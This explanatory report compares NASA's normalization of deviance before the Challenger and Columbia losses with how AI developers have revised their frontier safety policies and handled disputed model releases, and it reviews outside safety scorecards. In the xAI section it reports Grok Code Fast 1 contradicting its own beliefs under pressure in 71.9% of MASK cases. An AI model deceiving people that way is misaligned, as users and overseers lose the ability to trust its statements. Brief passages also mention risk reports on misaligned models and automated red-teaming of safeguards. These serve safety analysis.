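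The Board concluded that NASA had normalized foam loss in the same way as O-ring erosion. Vaughan advised the Board and joined its staff, and its chapter comparing the accidents relies heavily on her ideas, so its conclusion is less independent support for her account than it appears. But much of the evidence predates the accident, including the review slides and the dates on which managers opened and closed each anomaly, and anyone can check these records without accepting her theory.

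The comparison sometimes overstates the similarity. According to the Board, NASA had downgraded both problems over time, moving the booster joint from category 1 back to 1R. But by the earlier commission's account, only out-of-date documents still listed the joint as 1R. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers left. People at NASA may have accepted foam even more completely than O-ring erosion. Or they may have seen less to alarm them, in which case they had overlooked a danger more than they had explained it away.

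Investigators who know that foam destroyed a shuttle will find signs of danger in every old report about foam, but some people gave warnings before the accident. In 1990 a White House committee chaired by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, wrote that NASA was likely to lose another shuttle in the next several years, probably before it had finished the space station. In March 2000 a team that NASA had appointed after two close calls warned it against accepting risks just because earlier flights had succeeded, and said that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's risk management.

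These warnings are good evidence that outsiders could see NASA's safety practices weakening before anyone died, but weaker evidence that they could tell when an accident was coming. The Board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports, and with that many, some were bound to look prophetic. Others were reassuring. In 1996, the safety panel that had attacked Kraft's report the year before concluded that streamlining the programme hadn't created unacceptable risks.

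### What NASA built after Columbia

The Board asked NASA to change who held authority, because it thought new procedures alone wouldn't be enough. It recommended an independent engineering body that would decide what counted as an anomaly, grant all waivers of technical standards, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund this body, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The safety office at headquarters would also get direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, 17 years after the first commission had asked for something similar.

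NASA considered these ideas for the whole agency as well as the shuttle. A chapter of its follow-up review, *Organizational Structure*, lists the lack of authority and independence among safety and engineering staff as a problem, and calls for systematic checks and balances. In a statement carried by SpaceRef, some of the experts who reviewed the shuttle's return to flight praised the staff's work on individual recommendations, but believed that the organisational and behavioural problems were "still pervasive throughout the human spaceflight programs". They thought that many of the engineers and technicians had understood the lesson, but only some of the leaders had.

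Twenty years after the accident, NASA (2023) observed in its history newsletter that little of the management and leadership structure of 2003 remained. This doesn't show whether safety staff became more independent or, if they did, whether that lasted. NASA had also reorganised repeatedly between the two accidents, and the Board thought the agency's culture had survived every reorganisation.

The shuttle's later flights can't settle the matter either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights, then flew 22 more without a fatal accident before retiring the fleet. If the earlier loss rate had continued, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

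### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can isolate one part of Vaughan's explanation from the rest, which accident reports can't do because everything at NASA was happening at once. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied what people learn from a near miss, an event where luck helped prevent a failure. They suspected that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards, when they ought to be more worried.

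In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, students ran a simulated vehicle and decided each day what it should do. They had estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged, and the payoffs depended on their decisions. Everyone saw the same information about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option, even though the paragraph gave them little reason to take more risk if they already knew the odds.

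They explain this by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Two students can agree that there is a 10% chance of damage, yet one can be less frightened because nothing went wrong last time. A safety review that records only the probability would miss this difference. At an AI developer, for example, two reviewers might write down the same chance that a model could be misused, but the one who had approved several similar models without incident might be much more comfortable approving another.

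The experiment tests Vaughan's claim that surviving a warning makes the next one easier to tolerate. It shows that this can happen to one person in a short exercise, without a launch schedule or a hierarchy. It therefore doesn't test production pressure, structural secrecy, or how a group builds a shared belief over several years. Unlike the students, NASA's engineers also had tests and calculations to rely on. Students playing for small payoffs may also take risks they would refuse if lives were at stake.

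Later work suggests that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that, with hazards such as hurricanes, people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that hadn't happened, and became more cautious if they saw it as one that had almost happened. Someone whose house survives a hurricane may decide that the house is strong, but is more likely to buy insurance if a tree fell just beside it.

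The damage to *Atlantis* in 1988 plainly came close to causing a disaster, and NASA reacted strongly at the time. By 2003 the agency seems to have remembered mainly that *Atlantis* had landed safely. If so, a frightening near miss can restore people's caution for a while, much as an inspection does in a drug factory, but for that caution to last, somebody has to keep telling the story to people who weren't there.

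### The missing cases

Researchers have also found normalization of deviance outside NASA. In 2023, Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of it, covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence of the process in all five industries.

But the review was qualitative. Studies of this kind can document how nurses or rig workers come to accept a shortcut and justify it to each other, but they can't measure what share of accepted shortcuts end in an accident, or whether workplaces that accept more of them have more accidents. Researchers who use the term are also likely to have looked for it where they expected to find it, so a positive result in every industry is less surprising than it sounds.

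Accident studies have a more basic problem, which is that they leave out the organisations that had no accident. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run dangerous equipment, and 900 of them have accepted some anomaly. Each organisation has a 1% chance of a disaster, whether or not it has accepted an anomaly. On average there will be ten disasters, nine of them at organisations that accepted one. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find normalization in nine cases out of ten and may well conclude that it causes disasters, although in this example it has no effect on the risk.

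The example is deliberately extreme. In the shuttle's case, the accepted problems led physically to the accidents, because the seal and the foam that NASA had tolerated were the parts that failed. This is good evidence that accepting those anomalies was a mistake, but no organisation could operate a complicated machine if it stopped for every surprise.

How people judge NASA's decision to keep flying despite foam loss depends heavily on when they judge it. If the ramp shed foam on about 10% of flights, it did so roughly 11 times in 113 flights, and only one of those losses destroyed a shuttle. If NASA had retired the shuttle in 2002, a historian might have cited foam as a problem that engineers had sensibly learned to manage. The decision to keep flying would have been just as poorly supported, but nobody would have had a reason to investigate it.

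Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Besides *Challenger*, they study the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Organisations that haven't had a disaster rarely give researchers access to their records. A better study would list anomalies when managers accepted them and then follow all of them, including those that turned out to be harmless.

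### Organisations that did not fail

The Board did compare NASA with some successful organisations: the US Navy's programmes for nuclear reactors and submarine safety, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The reactor programme had much stronger evidence of safety than NASA had ever had. It had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the same reasoning as for the shuttle's first 24 flights, this record rules out, at 95% confidence, an accident rate above about one in 1,800 reactor-years.

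The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is the closest match to NASA's reforms, because the Navy also created it in response to a disaster. It began two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and the Board judged it still effective 40 years later. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule couldn't relax a safety requirement without approval from both the office in charge of that requirement and a separate office that checked compliance. NASA's shuttle managers had far more control over the engineering and the safety checks on their own programme.

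From 1996 the Navy's reactor programme also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA wasn't using its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers. The reactor programme kept a record of why each technical requirement existed, and its director served for at least eight years. Its leaders asked for dissenting opinions, and if there were none, managers had to examine the question critically themselves. But SUBSAFE was relatively protected from budget cuts, so it isn't clear how well its rules would have survived the pressures that NASA faced in the 1990s.

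The Aerospace Corporation offers the only direct comparison of failure rates. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checking may explain part of that gap, but the Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

The Board chose these organisations for their good records, so the comparison has the opposite bias from a study of disasters. The Board doesn't report how many anomalies the Navy accepted, or whether other organisations with equally independent safety offices had accidents. The comparison does establish that a demanding safety practice can last for decades in a large bureaucracy, and the Navy's didn't depend on each new manager choosing to keep it.

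## AI developers' published rules and release records

After each shuttle accident, investigators could read decades of NASA's internal records. Outsiders have no comparable archive for AI developers, but they can compare versions of a developer's frontier safety policy and check whether the developer followed its policy when it released a particular model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and listed the safeguards each level needed (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised that if it became able to build a more dangerous model before the required safeguards were ready, it would pause training or delay the release, which could have cost it a lot of money. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable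 for Anthropic to have one, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but changed much of the procedure. Anthropic had originally specified some of its tests in advance. Now it could use whatever tests it judged best, but had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The new version also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and downgraded the one for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching the downgraded threshold would lead only to more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability justified stronger safeguards.

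Another change lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that some had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Outsiders know about the weaker tests only because Anthropic disclosed them. The late evaluations were an omission, the missing techniques were thinning, and the longer interval was a formal revision. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and explained that the three-month deadline had encouraged rushed work. That is a good reason for a longer deadline, though a three-day overrun doesn't explain why the company needed three more months.

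In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added new thresholds but dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Within two months it activated the third level's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, so the old promise would have required it to define the fourth level's tests almost immediately.

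Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), revised again that May, still began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete logs of its AI development, test its safeguards and publish the results. It would "strongly consider" pausing if that made its models safer, but it promises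 to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

The rewrite also added new duties for Anthropic. It has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. It also has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself. Version 3.0 is therefore a formal revision that weakened the main rule and required more frequent reporting, though the reporting doesn't prevent a model from going ahead.

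### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. The thresholds were ambiguous in biology, for example, where Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

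Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's rewrite, thinks the old policy worked when its goals were difficult but achievable (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). For example, many teams had to change their products to block questions about biological and chemical weapons, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like the policy.

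The next safety levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause or near-pause that could last years. On his account, the staff lost the urgency of the earlier work because they didn't think they could reach this goal, which differs from the ordinary loss of energy after a launch.

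Karnofsky also describes pressure on the test results. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would force it to slow down while its rivals carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. The pressure he describes is very like the production pressure Vaughan found at NASA, and no accident had prompted him to describe it.

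His remedy is to soften the consequences of an unwelcome result, because people can report a high risk more honestly if the report won't automatically halt the company. That seems right, but a finding that doesn't halt anything also protects people less. Anthropic could instead have kept the automatic halt and had outsiders judge the risk, much as the Navy's submarine programme keeps safety approvals away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

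Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. Firstpost quotes him telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He has a point if a pause would simply let less careful companies take the lead, although Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

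Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2023 text only partly supports this. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the text's only such exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic introduced a broader exception in October 2024.

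Anthropic does not appear to have changed the rule to release a particular model. Two weeks before version 3.0, it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, though it found this increasingly hard to establish. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, and it had written a similar report anyway. Karnofsky also argues that waiting until the rule was about to stop a model would have set a much worse example.

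### Separate documents for regulators

California requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, but Anthropic didn't submit its Responsible Scaling Policy for this purpose. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic instead published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. She describes the new document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Her article draws on work by the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises.

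This arrangement meant that Anthropic could drop its promise to pause two months later without changing the compliance document it had written for the state. Anthropic says it wants the main policy to concentrate on the worst risks and will deal with other legal obligations elsewhere. That may well be its motive, but the effect is the same. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably pass the company, because the document requires so little.

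OpenAI made a similar division. On 28 May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. By OpenAI's account, then, the document for regulators covers only some of the company's practices.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind added and removed

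OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework, published that December, a "living document". Persuasion was one of the dangers it tracked, and a model would have reached the "Critical" level if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, explaining that it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. The revised framework (2025) concentrates on three areas, including biological and chemical abilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. A critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society needs its own defences against persuasive AI but argues that OpenAI still bears responsibility.

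OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) formally revised the company's rules. It weakened them by dropping a category of risk, but it also promised stronger requirements for showing that safeguards reduce a risk enough.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed the persuasion category, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies could read the same published research, so new evidence about persuasion can't fully explain their opposite choices.

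Google DeepMind also reversed one of its own changes. According to Williams and colleagues, its first framework, in 2024, didn't mention what other developers did. The February 2025 version made its adoption of some protections depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September, although it could still lower its security level for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Competitive pressure continued during those seven months, so a developer can tighten a rule it has loosened even under that pressure.

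### When a rival is less careful

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a policy, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared their own models' risk with that of rivals' models. A provision OpenAI added in April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta sets its thresholds by whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so if a rival's model could enable the same attack, Meta's might stay below the threshold.

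The argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from an equally capable model with no filters, filtering another model won't protect many people. Williams and colleagues reply that a company would need to know how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's own threshold, so it would struggle to judge a competitor's model. A second unfiltered model could also add to the danger, because some risks grow with the number of users and people could combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

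Small increases can also add up. Suppose companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each step raises the total risk by 5%, which everyone considers too little to matter. After ten steps the risk has grown by a factor of

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

or 63%, although nobody ever approved an increase of more than 5%. OpenAI's clause contains a partial defence. It promises to remain more protective than the other developer and to announce any adjustment. If it kept to that, it could never fall below its least careful rival, though that rival would still be setting the minimum.

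Anthropic's latest clauses instead require more care in some situations. If Anthropic clearly leads with a model that could automate AI research, it says it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions or wait until it can. These promises could discourage a race to the bottom, but they apply only when Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals, which it expects to lack often.

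### Four disputed releases

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until mid-April. It said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. If it did test the model, it was late in reporting the tests but didn't skip them. But calling the model experimental doesn't make much difference to the risk, since anyone could use it.

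On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a fresh evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Deep Think uses more computing power per question, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, but an increase that large seems to meet the description.

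When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said further tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If she is right, Google again published its report late. If Google's account is correct, it tested the update but published no separate results, so outsiders can't tell whether those tests were as thorough as the originals. The public evidence supports a charge that Google left information out of its reporting, but it doesn't establish that its testing became less thorough.

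OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex the same month. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity, and critics argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. Gallagher found that OpenAI announced the associated safeguards in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet its framework's standard. OpenAI said the framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the text and found no ambiguity.

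If the critics are right, OpenAI omitted a required safeguard. If OpenAI is right, it broke no rule, but the rule was much weaker than readers had thought. It also depended on an ability that OpenAI couldn't reliably measure, so the company could never be sure when the safeguards were due. OpenAI would do better to require them until it can show that a model lacks the ability.

xAI's case is the clearest, because its rule contained a number. Gallagher reports that its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. It replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a model that carries out tasks by itself may be more dangerous if it is dishonest. xAI ran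 the test and had the result, but omitted the response that its threshold called for.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. If the test had 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. A careful rule would require a model to score below the limit by more than the margin of error.

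In all four cases, the company argued that the rule, or part of it, didn't cover the model in question. Google called one model experimental and described another as a mode of an older one. OpenAI considered its model not independent enough, and xAI had built its model for coding. None of the companies argued that the rule was wrong. The exchanges resemble McDonald and Mulloy's dispute over the 40-degree limit on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

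An exemption can become normal if a company keeps granting it, but there are too few cases here to show that this has happened. These cases also can't be used to estimate how often developers break their rules, because the Midas Project looks for violations and critics have nothing to report when a release follows every rule.

### Practices that continued or grew

Several practices have lasted. Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards in May 2025 and has worked to improve them since. It still promises to maintain or strengthen them, although it has dropped the threat of a pause that originally drove the work. According to Karnofsky, public reporting may help them last, because when staff considered loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

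Reporting has become more extensive. Developers still normally publish system cards with major releases, and Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, six months after the first, and devotes more than 60 pages to the danger of misaligned models. A report of that length can still contain poor judgements, but it is hard to call it cursory. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own assessment, reached one of its goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who earned rewards for the same task.

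Outside testing has also continued. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 UK government evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic has kept its roughly yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. In April 2026 it gave its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

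If the Trust requests an outside review, Anthropic has to arrange it. Otherwise, the policy requires one only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In July 2026, Anthropic also reduced the number of staff who must see the complete report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, which is reasonable, but fewer employees can now notice that something is missing.

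### Are AI developers prone to normalization?

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI developers face the conditions that preceded *Challenger* and other disasters. Companies are under pressure to release models, and each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide. The developers also write, carry out and enforce their own rules, which the paper compares with Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers may be more vulnerable than NASA was, because they are younger organisations, face all of these conditions at once and work with systems that are harder to inspect.

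The argument about oversight is the strongest because it rests on how the companies' policies work. Other parts have less direct support. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers as it did at NASA, so that people who want to wait must show that a model is dangerous. Of the four works they cite for this, three were published between 2014 and 2018, before any frontier safety policy existed. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is better evidence, because OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards even though it couldn't reliably test for the ability that would have required them. Anthropic's 2024 policy revision is evidence against this shift, since it required a positive case that a model was far from a threshold.

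Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both could also happen at companies that were learning under difficult conditions. They propose a partial test. If companies are learning, policy changes should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, the rules should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more firmly established.

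### The test applied to two revisions

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. It didn't cite a new experiment or incident.

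Anthropic first activated the standard that month, with Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access, but he thinks this goal was unrealistic in the time available. Under that stricter reading, the old rule might well have delayed the release. The timing of the change fits a product launch better than new safety information, which is some evidence of normalization under the test. But the test's definition of a competitive event doesn't clearly cover a developer's own launch. Anthropic's argument about insiders could also be correct, even though the timing was convenient.

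Version 3.0 is harder to classify because it followed both new safety information and competitors' releases. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had difficulty ruling out dangerous research abilities in Claude Opus 4.6. Google updated Deep Think two days later and released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that month. Karnofsky had already been pushing for the change for about a year, so its publication date is weak evidence of what caused it.

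Rivals release models so often that almost any revision will seem to follow one. Suppose they launch an average of two important models a month, at random times. The chance of at least one launch in the month before any given date is:

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between 2023 and July 2026. Even if a rival had launched a model in the month before every revision, that would happen by chance about 31% of the time (a probability of about 0.86 for each revision, raised to the eighth power before rounding).

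The content of version 3.0 is also inconclusive. Anthropic weakened the promise to pause and expanded its clauses about competitors, as the normalization account predicts, but it also strengthened its reporting. Kaplan openly gave competition as a reason, so the revision was at least partly a response to rivals. However, Vaughan used "normalization" to describe a somewhat different process, in which NASA's engineers came to believe that eroded seals were acceptable. Anthropic still lists the stronger safeguards as what the industry would need to keep the risk low, and admits that it may go ahead without them. This looks more like a deliberate trade-off, which Vaughan argued NASA's managers had not made.

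A better test would compare weakened rules with strengthened ones across many companies. If both follow rivals' launches equally often, the launches probably don't explain the weakening. The people who judge whether each change weakened or strengthened a rule shouldn't know its date, and they should decide beforehand what counts as a competitive event.

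## Repeated scorecards of AI developers

Some outside groups compare many AI developers at once, and a few repeat the comparison every year or half-year. In principle, their scores could show that a company's safety review is weakening even if nobody inside the company says so.

A group that scores AI developers first breaks a broad idea such as risk assessment into indicators, which are questions that graders can answer from documents. One indicator might be whether outside experts tested a model before its release. The group then collects system cards, policies and research papers, and may send the companies a questionnaire. Graders either answer each question yes or no, or read all the evidence on a topic and give the company a letter grade for it. The group averages the results.

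To detect decay, graders must repeat the same questions later and judge the answers by the same standard. But a lower score doesn't prove that a company has become less careful. It may have published less about the same tests, or the graders may have become stricter. Its models may also have changed, so that tests that earned full marks last year now look inadequate.

Graders can also miss a decline in safety review, because a company that has cut it back may publish a system card that looks the same as before.

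### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The non-profit Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI safety index. The first used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The third, *AI Safety Index* (2025), used 35. The summer 2026 edition kept all 35 and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models. The two latest editions are therefore fairly easy to compare.

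In 2026 the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The experts could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute converted their grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

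| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | Neither time |
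| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | n/a | No |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects a small change in its score, from just above 2.3, the value of a C+, to just below it. The summer 2026 edition lists the grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI still scored higher than it had a year earlier, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave it a C with a score of 2.10.

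A couple of individual judgements could account for a change of 0.03. Suppose that three experts grade a domain, and two of them put OpenAI one step lower than last time, which costs about 0.3 points each. The overall score then falls by:

(2 × 0.3) / (3 × 6) ≈ 0.033

The panel itself also changed. Two of the eight experts from winter 2025 left, and one new expert joined.

The average score across all companies fell by 0.28 points between the two editions, partly because Mistral joined in the second with the lowest score. Among the eight companies in both editions, the average fell by 0.16 points.

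### Silence and stricter grading

Meta has improved in every edition, from an F in the first to scores of 1.06, 1.10 and 1.32. Some of the latest rise seems to reflect real work, since reviewers noted that Meta had run more internal and external tests and published a more detailed policy. But Meta also answered the 2026 survey after skipping the previous one, and one indicator gives credit just for answering. xAI stopped answering the survey, and its score fell by almost half.

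Changes in who answered the survey can't explain every drop in score, because Z.ai answered both times and still lost 0.24 points, while DeepSeek answered neither time and lost the most. In winter 2025 the institute was already urging DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to set up a basic risk-assessment process, so neither seems to have had much of a practice to lose. Yet both went from a D to an F for risk assessment. Most likely, the panel had become stricter or now expected more of companies with such capable models.

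The institute could easily test this by asking its current panel to regrade a few of the 2025 evidence files with the dates removed. If the panel gave a file a lower grade than it received in 2025, the difference would measure how much the standard had risen.

### Grades for practice and grades for promises

The risk assessment domain is the most relevant here because it covers tests that companies have carried out, while other domains cover their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in this domain. Google DeepMind stayed at C+ and Meta rose from D to D+, so stricter grading can't explain all of the changes.

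Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps novices. The winter 2025 edition listed it as a deterioration that Anthropic's latest round of tests included no such trial. By summer 2026, reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model the index examined.

For Anthropic, this looks like thinning, since the company dropped a demanding test it used to run. It may have had a defensible reason for doing so. A developer that already assumes its model is dangerous, and protects it accordingly, learns less from a trial of whether it is. Anthropic had also found the trials slow. But a developer still needs a way to tell when its model reaches the next threshold.

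Other criticisms in this domain may reflect better information. The 2026 survey asked companies to describe their financial and other ties to the outsiders who test their models. Reviewers then criticized Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying some of their testers, which limits the testers' independence. A company that has always paid its testers could lose marks the first time it discloses this. OpenAI was also the only company to explain how outside testing relates to its staff's use of a model, and it admitted that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers were right to worry about this, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had become slower or whether competitors that gave no explanation were better.

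The panel's most prominent complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. Reviewers liked its detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews of risk reports. Someone who followed only the grade would have concluded that Anthropic's policy had become stronger, even though the company gave up its main promise in the same period.

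### Mistral's objection

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that the index penalises open models like its own. Anyone can download Mistral's models, so business customers can add the safety controls that suit them. Mistral also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

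The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult to do once customers have their own copy. But releasing open models doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta has also released open models and has published one.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of its graders share that concern. This matters more for Mistral's F than for the trends, because a panel that is equally severe every time will give low scores but won't make a steady company appear to decline. The scores could still falsely show a decline if the graders grow more worried as models improve.

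### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer series. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that companies build their products on. The index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, from a model's training data to how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025.

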